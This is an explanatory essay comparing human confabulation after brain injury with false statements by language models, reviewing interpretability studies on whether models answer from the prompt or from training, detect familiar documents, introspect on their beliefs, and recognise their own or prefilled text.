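Schnider concludes that the brain has a "reality filter". A sight or thought calls up many associations, and the orbitofrontal cortex suppresses those that don't belong to the present before the person recognises what they are. Without the filter, a memory of feeding a baby feels like a current duty. The early timing would explain why patients are so sure of themselves, since the thought already seems real by the time they could examine it. But the recordings come from healthy people, and the filter's failure in patients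 is a hypothesis.

The filter may have developed from extinction, a simpler ability to learn that something no longer brings a reward. Monkeys with damage to the same region keep responding to signals that no longer bring a reward, and some neurons there fire when an expected reward does not come. In a similar test, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confabulated learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

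This judgement differs from reality monitoring. The woman in Bern had fed a baby once, so she was right that the memory came from experience and wrong that it applied now. The two judgements may still be linked. Schnider thinks people store each thought again after it has passed the filter, along with its status as real or not. If so, a broken filter causes source errors later. Confabulating patients do sometimes remember something as having happened when they had only talked about it.

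### Rival explanations

An older theory attributes confabulation to amnesia combined with damage to executive functions, such as planning and holding back a response. In some groups of patients, those with worse executive functions confabulated more, and a few patients recovered from confabulation and executive problems at the same time. But the two groups in Bern didn't differ on any executive test. One patient who acted on false beliefs was at most mildly impaired on three executive tests, and another who was severely impaired on all three never acted on false beliefs. Executive failure may make confabulation worse, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

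Other theories attribute confabulation to faulty checking of memories after retrieval. In Morris Moscovitch's version, healthy people search their memory deliberately and test what they find, while patients accept the first thing that comes to mind. In Marcia Johnson's version, which applies the source-monitoring framework, patients can't tell whether a memory comes from an event or from imagination. But when she and her colleagues tested a confabulating patient, he did no worse at source monitoring than patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate. This is only one case, but it suggests that poor source monitoring isn't enough to cause confabulation.

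Better evidence supports the idea that some patients have trouble with the content of memories. A group including Moscovitch found confabulators who failed both Schnider's task and one that required them to tell pictures from close look-alikes. In healthy people, noticing a look-alike also produces a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite polarity, so the two tasks probably rely on separate checks, and an injury could damage both.

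Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment for confabulation that took nine sessions over three weeks. Patients learned 12 items at a time, recalled them, and heard which answers were wrong. They confabulated less afterwards, while patients on a waiting list didn't improve. Triviño and colleagues think an early stage of retrieval had failed but the later, deliberate checks still worked. That is plausible, because feedback would do little for someone who couldn't check their answers. But the sessions trained attention as well as checking, so we can't tell from the trial which helped.

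Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that confabulators have a disturbed sense of personal time. Patients asked about yesterday often describe a routine from before their injury, such as going to work. On this theory, they mistake something they did many times for a single event. In an experiment by Dalla Barba's group, participants studied some items once and others four times. Confabulators, unlike other amnesic patients, tended to say they had seen the repeated items only once. Schnider's patients also had trouble comparing intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds, although he isn't sure what that means.

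The two theories differ mainly on which parts of the brain are involved. Dalla Barba and La Corte locate the sense of personal time in the hippocampus. They argue that people confabulate only if at least part of the hippocampus survives and passes on information distorted by damage elsewhere, which can be in any of more than 20 places. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus. Schnider replies that some confabulators have extensive damage there. In one of his cases, however, the inflammation was severe only on the left side, so that case also fits Dalla Barba and La Corte's theory.

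They also doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as a restaurant dinner in 200 to 300 milliseconds. Schnider's filter would need to do less, because it only has to detect that a memory doesn't fit the present. A harder objection to answer is that the task covers minutes, while patients confuse the present with events from decades ago. The link with recovery suggests that the task probably measures something relevant, but it doesn't show that one mechanism covers both time spans. Schnider's theory also doesn't explain why the memory that gets through is so often a habit.

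According to another theory, patients recall what they would like to be true. Some studies found that confabulations tend to be pleasant. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gave 19 healthy people a version of the picture task with pleasant and neutral photographs. The filter's signal appeared for both kinds and did not differ significantly in size. This counts against the idea that pleasant memories pass the filter more easily, though a study of 19 people could miss a small effect. Wishes might still influence which story a patient tells once the filter has failed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because some confabulations are unpleasant.

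The most familiar theory is that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. To test it, Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 ordinary questions with 15 about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nobody can remember her, so someone who habitually fills gaps should make something up. The confabulators answered an average of 3.2 of the 15 questions about nonexistent things, compared with 1.1 for other amnesic patients and 0.8 for healthy people. The difference wasn't significant, but only five confabulators took the test. Two of them answered more of these questions than any healthy person did, and two others answered none.

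Dalla Barba and La Corte report similar results with questions that have real answers but that people wouldn't be expected to remember, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Confabulating patients often say "I don't know" to these, as healthy people do, but give a false account when asked about last night's dinner. This suggests they can recognise some gaps in their memory. Gap-filling may explain some momentary confabulations, but it doesn't explain why patients act on false beliefs, for example by packing a suitcase.

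### Invented reasons for one's own actions

People can also confabulate about why they did something. The best-known cases are split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw visible only to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene visible only to his right. He then picked matching cards, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled most of his speech, had no access to the snowy scene. When asked about the shovel, he explained that you need one to clean out the chicken shed, instead of saying he didn't know why he had picked it.

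Healthy people do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, as an observer would, and mistake the inference for direct knowledge of their own minds.

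The stocking study is weaker evidence of confabulation than the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and come to like the last one best, in which case its knit really did seem better to them when they chose. With the split-brain patient, the experimenters knew what had prompted the choice and that the speaking hemisphere hadn't seen it.

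### Is "confabulation" the right word for AI errors?

Many people call false statements by language models hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a false perception and that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", because the model assembles a false account from what it has learned. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton proposed the same term that year in a letter to JAMA Internal Medicine, partly to avoid stigmatising people who hallucinate. The physician Teva Brender agreed about the stigma. But he replied that "confabulation" also humanises AI, since a phrase like "without the intention of deceit" implies intentions, according to AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*. This objection isn't very strong, because something with no intentions has no intention to deceive.

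A larger problem is that AI researchers use "confabulation" in incompatible ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for arbitrary wrong answers. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may give the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define it in almost the opposite way, as a confident error that persists through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model can produce the right answer. *ReFACT* (2025) uses the word for plausible text with subtle factual mistakes, whether or not they recur.

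Kim and colleagues justify their definition by appealing to the clinical meaning of confabulation, which they take to be errors caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge. This description only partly fits the patients, because some who confabulate store new information normally and tell stories that draw on memories they have.

Confabulation, in the broad sense of a false statement made without intent or awareness, describes the observable behaviour of both patients and language models. Both can produce fluent, plausible falsehoods with nothing in the wording to warn the listener. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) accept the term for language models on these grounds, but they say the similarity is in behaviour, not in the underlying mechanism.

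*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) goes further and calls the parallel with Korsakoff patients formal, tracing their confabulation to hippocampal damage. But Schnider and, separately, Dalla Barba and La Corte find that such damage typically causes amnesia without confabulation. Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a left hemisphere that has lost the guidance of the right. Many confabulating patients do have damage on the right, including most of those in Triviño's trial. But matching damage on the left often destroys language, which makes such patients hard to test, and in Schnider's patients the deciding factor was damage to the orbitofrontal region.

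The comparison is also weak in its most common use, which is to describe a model that invents an answer to a question it has no information about. Many patients who confabulate answer "I don't know" to such questions. A model that invented a biography of Princess Lolita would be behaving more as the old gap-filling theory describes than as the woman in Bern did.

Patients also had a working filter before their injury, and most of Schnider's patients recovered it. A language model has no healthy earlier state to compare it with. De Boer and colleagues say models have no built-in fact-checking and no robust way of tracking sources. A model could still have learned such a check in training, but researchers would have to find it in the activations, because they can't infer it from the model's likeness to patients.

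## Answers read from the prompt and answers recalled from training

Researchers can look for such a check in how a model answers factual questions, because they can control what its prompt contains. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt with an invented biography of the boxer Mike Tyson, in which he works as a New York firefighter from 1980 to 1984. The prompt then asks what Tyson has worked as. The model can read "firefighter" from the prompt or recall "boxer" from its weights, so its answer shows which source it used.

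### How each answer reaches the output

A transformer computes the next token from the vector at the last position of the text, so an answer has to reach that position whether it was read from the prompt or recalled from training. In both cases, attention does the final step of moving it there, but it collects the information from different places.

When the model recalls "boxer", its MLPs first add stored associations about Tyson, including his profession, to the vector at his name. At a later token, once the question is clearly about a profession, attention picks out that attribute and passes it on. Mor Geva and colleagues described these steps in 2023.

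The model can answer "firefighter" by copying the word from the prompt. Each attention layer has several heads, which do the query, key and value calculation in parallel with their own weights. Some of these heads specialise in copying. *DySCO* (2026) describes these retrieval heads as attending strongly to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is generating. In the Tyson example, the head's query at the last position matches its key at "firefighter", and the value from that position makes the word more likely. Typically, fewer than 5% of a model's heads are retrieval heads.

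Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for the heads behind each route in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models some questions with a document that stated a false answer, and others with no document. For every head, they estimated its contribution to the answer by tracing the answer's score back through the layers. They then ranked the heads by

D = (average contribution to the false answer, with a document) − (average contribution to the correct answer, without one)

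They called the 100 heads with the highest D "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest D "parametric heads". One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 heads.

In Llama, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered the score for correct answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the kind of question, while removing random heads made almost no difference. Removing the parametric heads made the model follow false documents slightly more often. Removing the in-context heads also hurt answers to questions that came without a document, apparently because some of these heads, in the middle layers, process the question itself. The in-context heads that copy the answer are mostly in later layers.

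The researchers also transplanted the outputs of heads from one run to another. In one test, they inserted the outputs of the question-processing heads from a question about one person into a run containing only someone else's biography, with no question. Llama then gave the kind of information the original question had asked for, with a score of 95 out of 100, compared with 18 for random heads. When they made the retrieval heads attend to a poem title hidden in a biography, the model copied out the title (93 against 16). Parametric heads had a weaker effect, perhaps because recall also depends on the MLPs, which this study left out. Inserting these heads' outputs from a statement about one person into a question about another made the model give the first person's details with a score of only 39, against 7 for random heads.

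Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, traced names through the layers with a probe that could be pointed at any name. They too found that different sets of attention heads move contextual and parametric knowledge between tokens. Traces of both answers persisted through the layers when the two sources disagreed, while evidence for the shared answer built up when they agreed. The amount of that evidence determined how strongly it influenced the output.

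The division between heads may be less clean than this suggests. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that some highly influential heads contribute to both memory and context at once. Both results can be true, because Kahardipraja and colleagues picked heads from the two ends of a ranking. Their groups were bound to look distinct, and about 800 of Llama's heads belong to neither.

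### Making only one source available

Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify answers as copied from the prompt or recalled from training, based on how strongly each retrieval head favoured the answer's first token. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. The heads' attention also pointed to the right place in the document in 84% to 97% of cases.

But they trained this probe on documents that contradict what the model has learned. Its signal could come from the contradiction itself, and most real documents don't contradict the model. Brink and colleagues built their dataset, AttriWiki, so that each answer has one available source and nothing conflicts with it.

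The passages come from an initial set of 20,000 Wikipedia pages. One describes the Battle of Evesham in 1265, in which Prince Edward led the forces of his father, King Henry III. Three prompts test whether a model knows the king's name without being shown it. The first is a direct question, the second is a dialogue in which Alice can't remember the name and Bob is about to supply it, and the third is the passage itself, cut off just before the name. If the model produces the name even once, it counts as known. By this test, the models knew roughly half the names.

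OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini then deletes the name if the model under study can recall it from training. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini deletes a different name, so that signs of editing don't distinguish the two kinds of passage. It also adds an unfinished sentence for the model under study to complete, such as "The king of England during the battle was named". This process produces 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

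Even in this design, the recalled answers depend partly on the prompt. The edited passage no longer contains "Henry III", but it still describes the battle and mentions his son, and the model uses those clues to recall the name. Calling an answer recalled means only that the name came from training.

The main probe reads all the layers at one token. With h₁ to h_L as the vectors after each of the model's L layers, it first computes a weighted average:

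h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

It then turns this into a probability that the name came from memory:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h̄ + b)))

As in any linear probe, w holds the weights and b is the constant. The layer weights α add up to one. Training sets them together with w and b, so the probe learns which layers to rely on.

Brink and colleagues tried the probe at the first token the model generates and at the last token of the name. At the first generated token, the probe relied most on layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. At the last token of the name, the layer it relied on most was two to five layers earlier.

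They measured performance with macro-F1. For each source, F1 combines the number of correct detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average for the two sources. Guessing gives about 0.5 here and a perfect probe gets 1.

| What the classifier reads | Macro-F1 across the three models |
|---|---|
| Only the wording of the passage | 0.65–0.67 |
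| Final layer, first generated token | 0.84 |
| All layers, first generated token | 0.91–0.92 |
| Final layer, last token of the name | 0.85–0.90 |
| All layers, last token of the name | 0.94–0.96 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added only about one point, for a best score of 0.96. The wording of the passages contains some information about the source, but the activations contain much more.

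The probe also worked on two other question datasets without retraining. SQuAD provides passages that contain the answers, and Brink and colleagues kept only questions that the model couldn't answer without them. WebQuestions has no passages, so the model has to recall the answers from training. The probe identified the expected source for 92% to nearly 100% of the answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would do just as well on these two datasets.

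### The source of the answer, or its presence in the prompt?

AttriWiki has a similar weakness. The name always appears in the passage when the prompt is the source and never when memory is. So the probe could get a perfect score by detecting that the model is repeating a word from earlier in the text. Repetition should be especially easy to detect at the last token of the name, when the model has written all of it. That could be one reason the scores are higher there.

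Brink and colleagues ran three tests of such shortcuts, all at the first generated token. First, they added random passages to questions that the model could answer from memory. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't just detect whether a passage is present.

In another test, the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the prompt. Brink and colleagues conclude that the probe doesn't merely detect whether a fact is stored in the weights. They are right, but a probe that only detected whether the passage contained the answer would give the same result. Nobody knows which source the model used for these questions, so the test can't show whether the probe was correct.

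The most informative test used decoys, passages that contain the right answer in an unrelated context. On Llama, the linear probe was 72.4% accurate, while the neural network probe fell to 54.1%, close to guessing. The neural network probe had done slightly better than the linear one on AttriWiki. The linear probe therefore detects something beyond the presence of the answer, but a matching word in the prompt often misleads it.

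In some of those apparent mistakes, "prompt" may be the correct label. The researchers didn't check that the decoy passages were unrelated, and a model might copy a word even from an unrelated passage because it fits the question. Switching off the retrieval heads on these questions would help to settle this, because an answer that came from memory should stay the same. The AttriWiki results show that activations encode something closely related to the source, but not that the model uses this signal.

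The probe's output is still related to whether answers are correct. When a question required memory but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more common. When the answer was in the passage but the probe indicated memory, they were about 30% more common. These are relative increases, so a 70% rise would take an error rate from 20% to 34%. Relying on the wrong source may cause the errors, but difficult questions could also make both more likely. Many answers from the right source were also wrong.

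### Probes trained on conflicts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, had taken the opposite approach and made the sources contradict each other. They first recorded how a model completed a sentence such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They then stated a different completion, choosing from those the model considered least likely, and asked again:

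"Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of"

If the model answered "Japan", they labelled the source as the prompt. If it repeated its original answer, they labelled the source as memory. They discarded all other answers. The original answer didn't have to be true, since the aim was to find out what the model had learned.

Linear classifiers were trained on some kinds of facts, such as geography, and tested on others, such as religion. The best result was 87% for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, where guessing would give 50%. It came from layer 15, at the end of the repeated phrase, just before the answer. The classifiers already did better than chance at the false word ("Japan" in the example), which comes before the question. At the first token of the prompt, they were right about half the time, as expected, because no conflict had appeared yet.

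These classifiers predict whether a model will answer from the prompt or from its training when the two conflict. Brink and colleagues object that this isn't the same as detecting where an answer came from, because a model can read an answer from a document that doesn't conflict with its training. The objection also applies to the probe on retrieval heads.

The two kinds of signal seem to overlap, though. On conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, the AttriWiki probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 without training on any conflicts, while classifiers trained on conflicts reached 0.64 to 0.76. Part of this advantage may come from the AttriWiki probe reading the first token of the answer, when the model has already begun to write "Japan" or something else. The other classifiers have to predict the outcome from the token before.

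The AttriWiki probe also did much worse on conflicts than on its own test data. It did badly on some subjects, such as companies and their products, where it scored only 0.37 for Mistral and 0.54 for Llama. AttriWiki contains almost no facts of this kind, so an operator would have to train such a probe on suitable material, and would need a separate probe for each model.

### When the document and the memory agree

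In everyday use, a document often states a fact the model also learned in training, which makes it less clear what "the source" of the answer means. Suppose, as a simplification, that the parametric heads add 6 points to the score of "boxer" and the retrieval heads add 7 points to whatever profession the document states. If the document states "firefighter", then "firefighter" outscores "boxer" 7 to 6. If it states "boxer", both sets of heads contribute to its score of 13, and removing either set would leave the answer unchanged.

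If a probe gives a single number between "memory" and "prompt", a middling number could mean that both contributed a lot or that neither did. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) instead uses two directions in the activations, so that the contributions of memory and the prompt can vary separately.

Users often want to know whether the model would still have followed the document if the document had given a different answer. That may depend on how familiar the subject is to the model. According to Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, models tend to rely on training for facts they are confident about and on the prompt for less familiar ones.

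Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address cases where the prompt and the training data support the same answer. They run the model twice, once with the document and once without it, and call the method Computational Reality Monitoring, after the human ability. They compare documents the model probably saw in training with ones it probably didn't. Reading a familiar document should change the model's activations differently from reading a new one.

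For each layer, they take the activations at the last token with the document (h_c) and without it (h₀), and project the difference onto a direction v:

shift = (h_c − h₀)·v

Yu and colleagues used 100 of the documents to find v, the direction along which these differences vary most. For example, if h₀ is (1, 2), h_c is (3, 1) and v is (0.8, −0.6), the difference is (2, −1) and the shift is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 2.2. A logistic classifier then combines the shifts from about 10 to 23 layers with two measures of how much the document changed the output, though these two measures added almost nothing.

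The main test used nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 250 short Wikipedia passages for each model. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of document apart ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that use only how predictable the text is to the model scored 0.55 to 0.60.

That comparison favors the new method, because the simpler ones had no access to activations. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's final-layer activations for the document alone, which scored between 0.72 and 0.83. The new method, which compares two runs, beat this classifier by 0.05 to 0.18 on the seven Mistral and Qwen models but did worse on both Llama models. A good part of the signal is therefore about the document itself, regardless of what the model does with it.

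The results also vary between analyses, and the paper doesn't explain well why. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.78 in the main results but 0.96 in several later ones, on what appears to be the same task. A version of the method that uses the labels to choose the direction v scores 0.97 to 0.98, but that score is probably inflated because the 100 labelled passages it learned the direction from were also among the 250 used in the test.

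### What the noise tests show

To find out which layers carry the signal, Yu and colleagues first patched the activations at the last token, replacing them with those from the run without the document. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, probably because later layers could recover the information from other tokens.

They then added random noise at every token:

h′ = h + ε × σ(h) × z

Here σ(h) is the usual spread of the activations in that layer, z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and ε sets the strength of the noise. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, weak noise in layer 6 alone lowered the AUROC by 0.30. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same noise in layer 28, which had seemed the most informative, lowered it by only 0.001. Yu and colleagues suspected that Llama spreads the information over several layers, so they added noise to whole blocks.

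With stronger noise (ε = 0.5) in layers 25 to 31, Llama's AUROC fell by 0.02. Noise in Mistral's middle layers lowered it by 0.045. Both drops are about the size of the variation between different splits of the data. Noise in the first eight or so layers lowered the AUROC far more in all three models, by 0.26 to 0.41. But everything the model computes later depends on those layers, so noise there would ruin almost any signal. Qwen's result is hard to interpret for the same reason, since layer 6 is one of these early layers.

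The noise tests also measure only how well the classifier works after noise is added. They can show that information about the document passes through certain layers, but not that the model relies on it when choosing between memory and the document. Testing that would require checking whether the noise changes the model's answers.

### Old and new articles

A more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues used dates to decide which documents a model had seen. They took the "seen" passages from Wikipedia before 20 March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after 1 February 2018. Later articles are more likely to cover recent people and events, and the activations could reflect that difference.

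To test whether topic explained the result, the researchers matched each older passage with the most similar newer one. The AUROC hardly changed for Qwen and Mistral and fell by 0.06 for Llama. This makes topic an unlikely explanation, but the matching doesn't control for date. A model could still easily tell that an article about the 2020 Olympics is later than one about the 2016 Olympics, even though both are on the same topic.

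The labels may also be wrong. All nine models came out in 2024, and Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, so their training data could well include many of the articles from after February 2018. If so, the classifier can't have been separating seen from unseen documents, and date would be one of the few differences left.

The method performed near chance on another benchmark, MIMIR, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues say that the seen and unseen documents there come from different collections, and that their method works only when the two groups are otherwise alike. This explanation is hard to accept, because any differences in style or subject should make the groups easier for a classifier to separate. The near-chance score suggests that the activations contained no usable trace of training or of any other difference between the groups.

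The method did work on a set of book excerpts, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 for three models. Here, "seen" means the book was in Books3, a known training collection. This result makes Wikipedia's dates less likely to be the whole explanation. But if excerpts from the same book appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, the classifier could have learned to recognise particular books.

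A better test would use a model whose training data is public. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 and searched its training data to confirm that the model had seen certain facts and to count how often the subjects of those facts appeared. But their questions about unseen facts concern events after 25 March 2025, so the effect of a fact's date can't be separated from the effect of the model having seen it. To separate the two, researchers would need articles from the same period, some of which happened to be left out of the training data.

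Even a perfect detector of documents seen in training wouldn't reveal the source of an answer. A model that saw a document in training may still read the answer from the copy in its prompt, and a new document may repeat facts that the model learned elsewhere. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". It compares groups of documents, so it can't replace methods that check each sentence of an answer against a source.

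### Can a model predict which source will win?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can itself report on the signals that researchers have so far read from outside. They gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how dominant "Paris" and "Rome" each were in the activations across the layers. They called this belief dominance and sorted the values for each answer into three levels. The model then saw 30 examples labelled with their level and had to predict the level for new ones. The researchers took success as a sign that the model could monitor its own beliefs.

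In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether the labels could be predicted without any access to those beliefs. They trained simple probes on input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. One probe received only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer (France and Rome), and another received only those of the true and false answers (Paris and Rome). Neither received the rest of the prompt, so they had no information about how the model handled the conflict.

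The dataset had 900 examples, half for training and half for testing. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Predictor | Llama 3-70B, true answer | Llama 3-70B, false answer | Gemma 3-27B, true answer | Gemma 3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
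| Probe on true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column, and the models did not do very well. For the false answer, always choosing the most common level would have beaten both models. That baseline is hard to beat here because the models and probes learned from examples in which the three levels were equally common. On a test set with equal numbers of each level, the models did slightly better than chance, and the probes matched or beat them.

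Singh and colleagues suggest that the names work as clues because some are more common than others. Models recall facts about well-known subjects more reliably, and this affects how readily they accept a contradiction. A model could therefore guess from Paris's fame that its belief about the city is strong, just as an outsider could.

The same concern applies to the classifiers of Tighidet and colleagues, since famous names might help to predict whether a model answers from the prompt or from training. Their check at the first token shows that the beginning of the subject's name isn't enough to predict this, but it doesn't rule out that the full name and the false answer together are enough.

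As further evidence, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that injecting a vector for the false answer made the model predict higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true one. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the vector affects the prediction. The model may estimate dominance from its representations of the two names, in which case injecting one of them would change the estimate even if the model wasn't monitoring its beliefs.

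The probes' success proves only that the models could have relied on the names, not that they did. A stricter test would compare prompts with the same names but differently worded evidence, so that "Paris" dominates in some and "Rome" in others. The names alone would then not help predict the level.

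## Recognising text the model wrote itself

A model normally writes its answer itself, whether the facts come from a document or from training, unless someone has prefilled part of it. G. and Lindsey tested whether models respond differently to their own words than to someone else's. They looked at how confidently a model continues a text and how it answers when asked who wrote it.

They measured confidence with two quantities. Entropy (H) is how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Surprise (S) is how improbable the token that then arrives was:

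H = −Σ p ln p

S = −ln p(token)

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1:

H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

S ≈ 0.11 if "Paris" arrives, or 2.30 if "Lyon" does

If the model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. When the software draws the token from the model's probabilities, its surprise equals the entropy on average. Text by another author isn't drawn from those probabilities, so its average surprise can be higher than the entropy.

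### Entropy on a model's own text

On its own chat answers, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web pages. This contrast overstates the effect of authorship, because the web pages also covered other subjects and had no role tags.

A fairer test used five assistant models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi, with 27 to 72 billion parameters). Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers, placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model just wrote more predictable text, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

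When Llama read the answers in the user's turn or without role tags, its own answers still gave the lowest entropy, but by a smaller margin, so the tags also had an effect. The pattern across the five models also held when a system prompt told all of them to write as pirates or as scientists.

The entropy gap depended on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no gap, while those with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text.

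It also depended on training. A base model has learned only to predict text and has had no training as an assistant. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers. That alone proves little, because the assistant version had written Llama's answers, so none of the texts was the base model's own. The OLMo-3 model with 32 billion parameters allows a better test, since it is available at each stage of its training. G. and Lindsey had each version read text that it had written itself, and compared its entropy with that on other models' text:

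| Version of OLMo-3 | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same | About the same |
| After training on example answers | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a much wider gap |

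The example answers and the pairs came from elsewhere, so a model doesn't need to practise on its own output to develop the effect.

The results on size and training have a weakness, though, because they compare each model's own text with a fixed collection of answers from the five large models. Larger or further-trained models may write more predictable text, which would widen the gap even if the models did not recognise their own text. Only the test in which the five models read each other's answers rules this out.

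### How surprise changes entropy

G. and Lindsey suspected that models keep track of how surprising the incoming tokens are and become more confident when there are few surprises. To test this, they took a fixed text, appended a single token, and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′). They did this with tokens of 20 different ranks, from the most likely to quite unlikely ones. The change in entropy was roughly a linear function of the excess surprise:

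(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar for an assistant model in a chat, the same model on web text, and a base model on web text. But β was strongly negative in the chat and near zero in the other two cases.

In an invented example, a = 0.2 and β = −0.3 for the chat, and the entropy is 0.5. A token with a surprise of 0.5, the expected amount, lowers the entropy to 0.35, while a token with a surprise of 2 raises it to 0.65. On web text, with β = 0, the same tokens would give entropies of 0.5 and 0.8.

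The researchers attribute the difference in β to the chat format. However, they measured the chat examples only at the very start of the answer, where the first word may determine much of the answer regardless of format.

They also looked for a representation of surprise in the model's activations. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. Without changing the text, they then pushed the activations in the first half of the layers towards one of these averages. Pushing towards the average for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the output, and towards the average for unsurprising tokens lowered it. The internal representation of surprise is therefore one cause of the output's entropy.

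The model also encodes entropy itself but hardly uses that encoding. In chats, steering the encoding across its full range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats.

Surprise could explain part of the gap between a model's own text and other text without any judgement about authorship. A model's own words tend to match its predictions, so surprise stays low and entropy falls. The same would happen with a famous speech that the model had memorised.

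Plans matter too. Over 50 runs of a request to think of a food, the assistant version of Llama settled on the same food far more often than the base version did. It had largely committed itself to a topic before writing the first word. G. and Lindsey then prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". This fits the plan after a request to describe haggis, but usually not after the open request. In the second case, the model's entropy was higher over the rest of the answer. The same happened in all eight subjects they tried, from sport to philosophers. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its figure and abstract agree on this one.)

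In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request, so an open request probably doesn't raise entropy just by leaving more room for different answers.

### Changing the plan behind an answer

Entropy shows only that a model handles the two kinds of text differently. To test whether Llama-3.1-70B could report a prefill, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer and say whether the beginning had been prefilled. They then patched the cache at the user's tokens to test whether this verdict depended on the stored plan.

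In the version described earlier, the model chose a food freely and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers swapped in the cache from the haggis request, the stored plan no longer matched the answer, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. They produced this false alarm in all eight subjects. In five, it occurred when the swap began with the first word of the answer. The other three needed a different starting point.

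The reverse patch also worked. The researchers prefilled text about haggis after the open request, which the model flagged, and then patched in the cache from the matching request. They tested the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The patch reduced the probability the model gave the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and 0.16 in the fifth.

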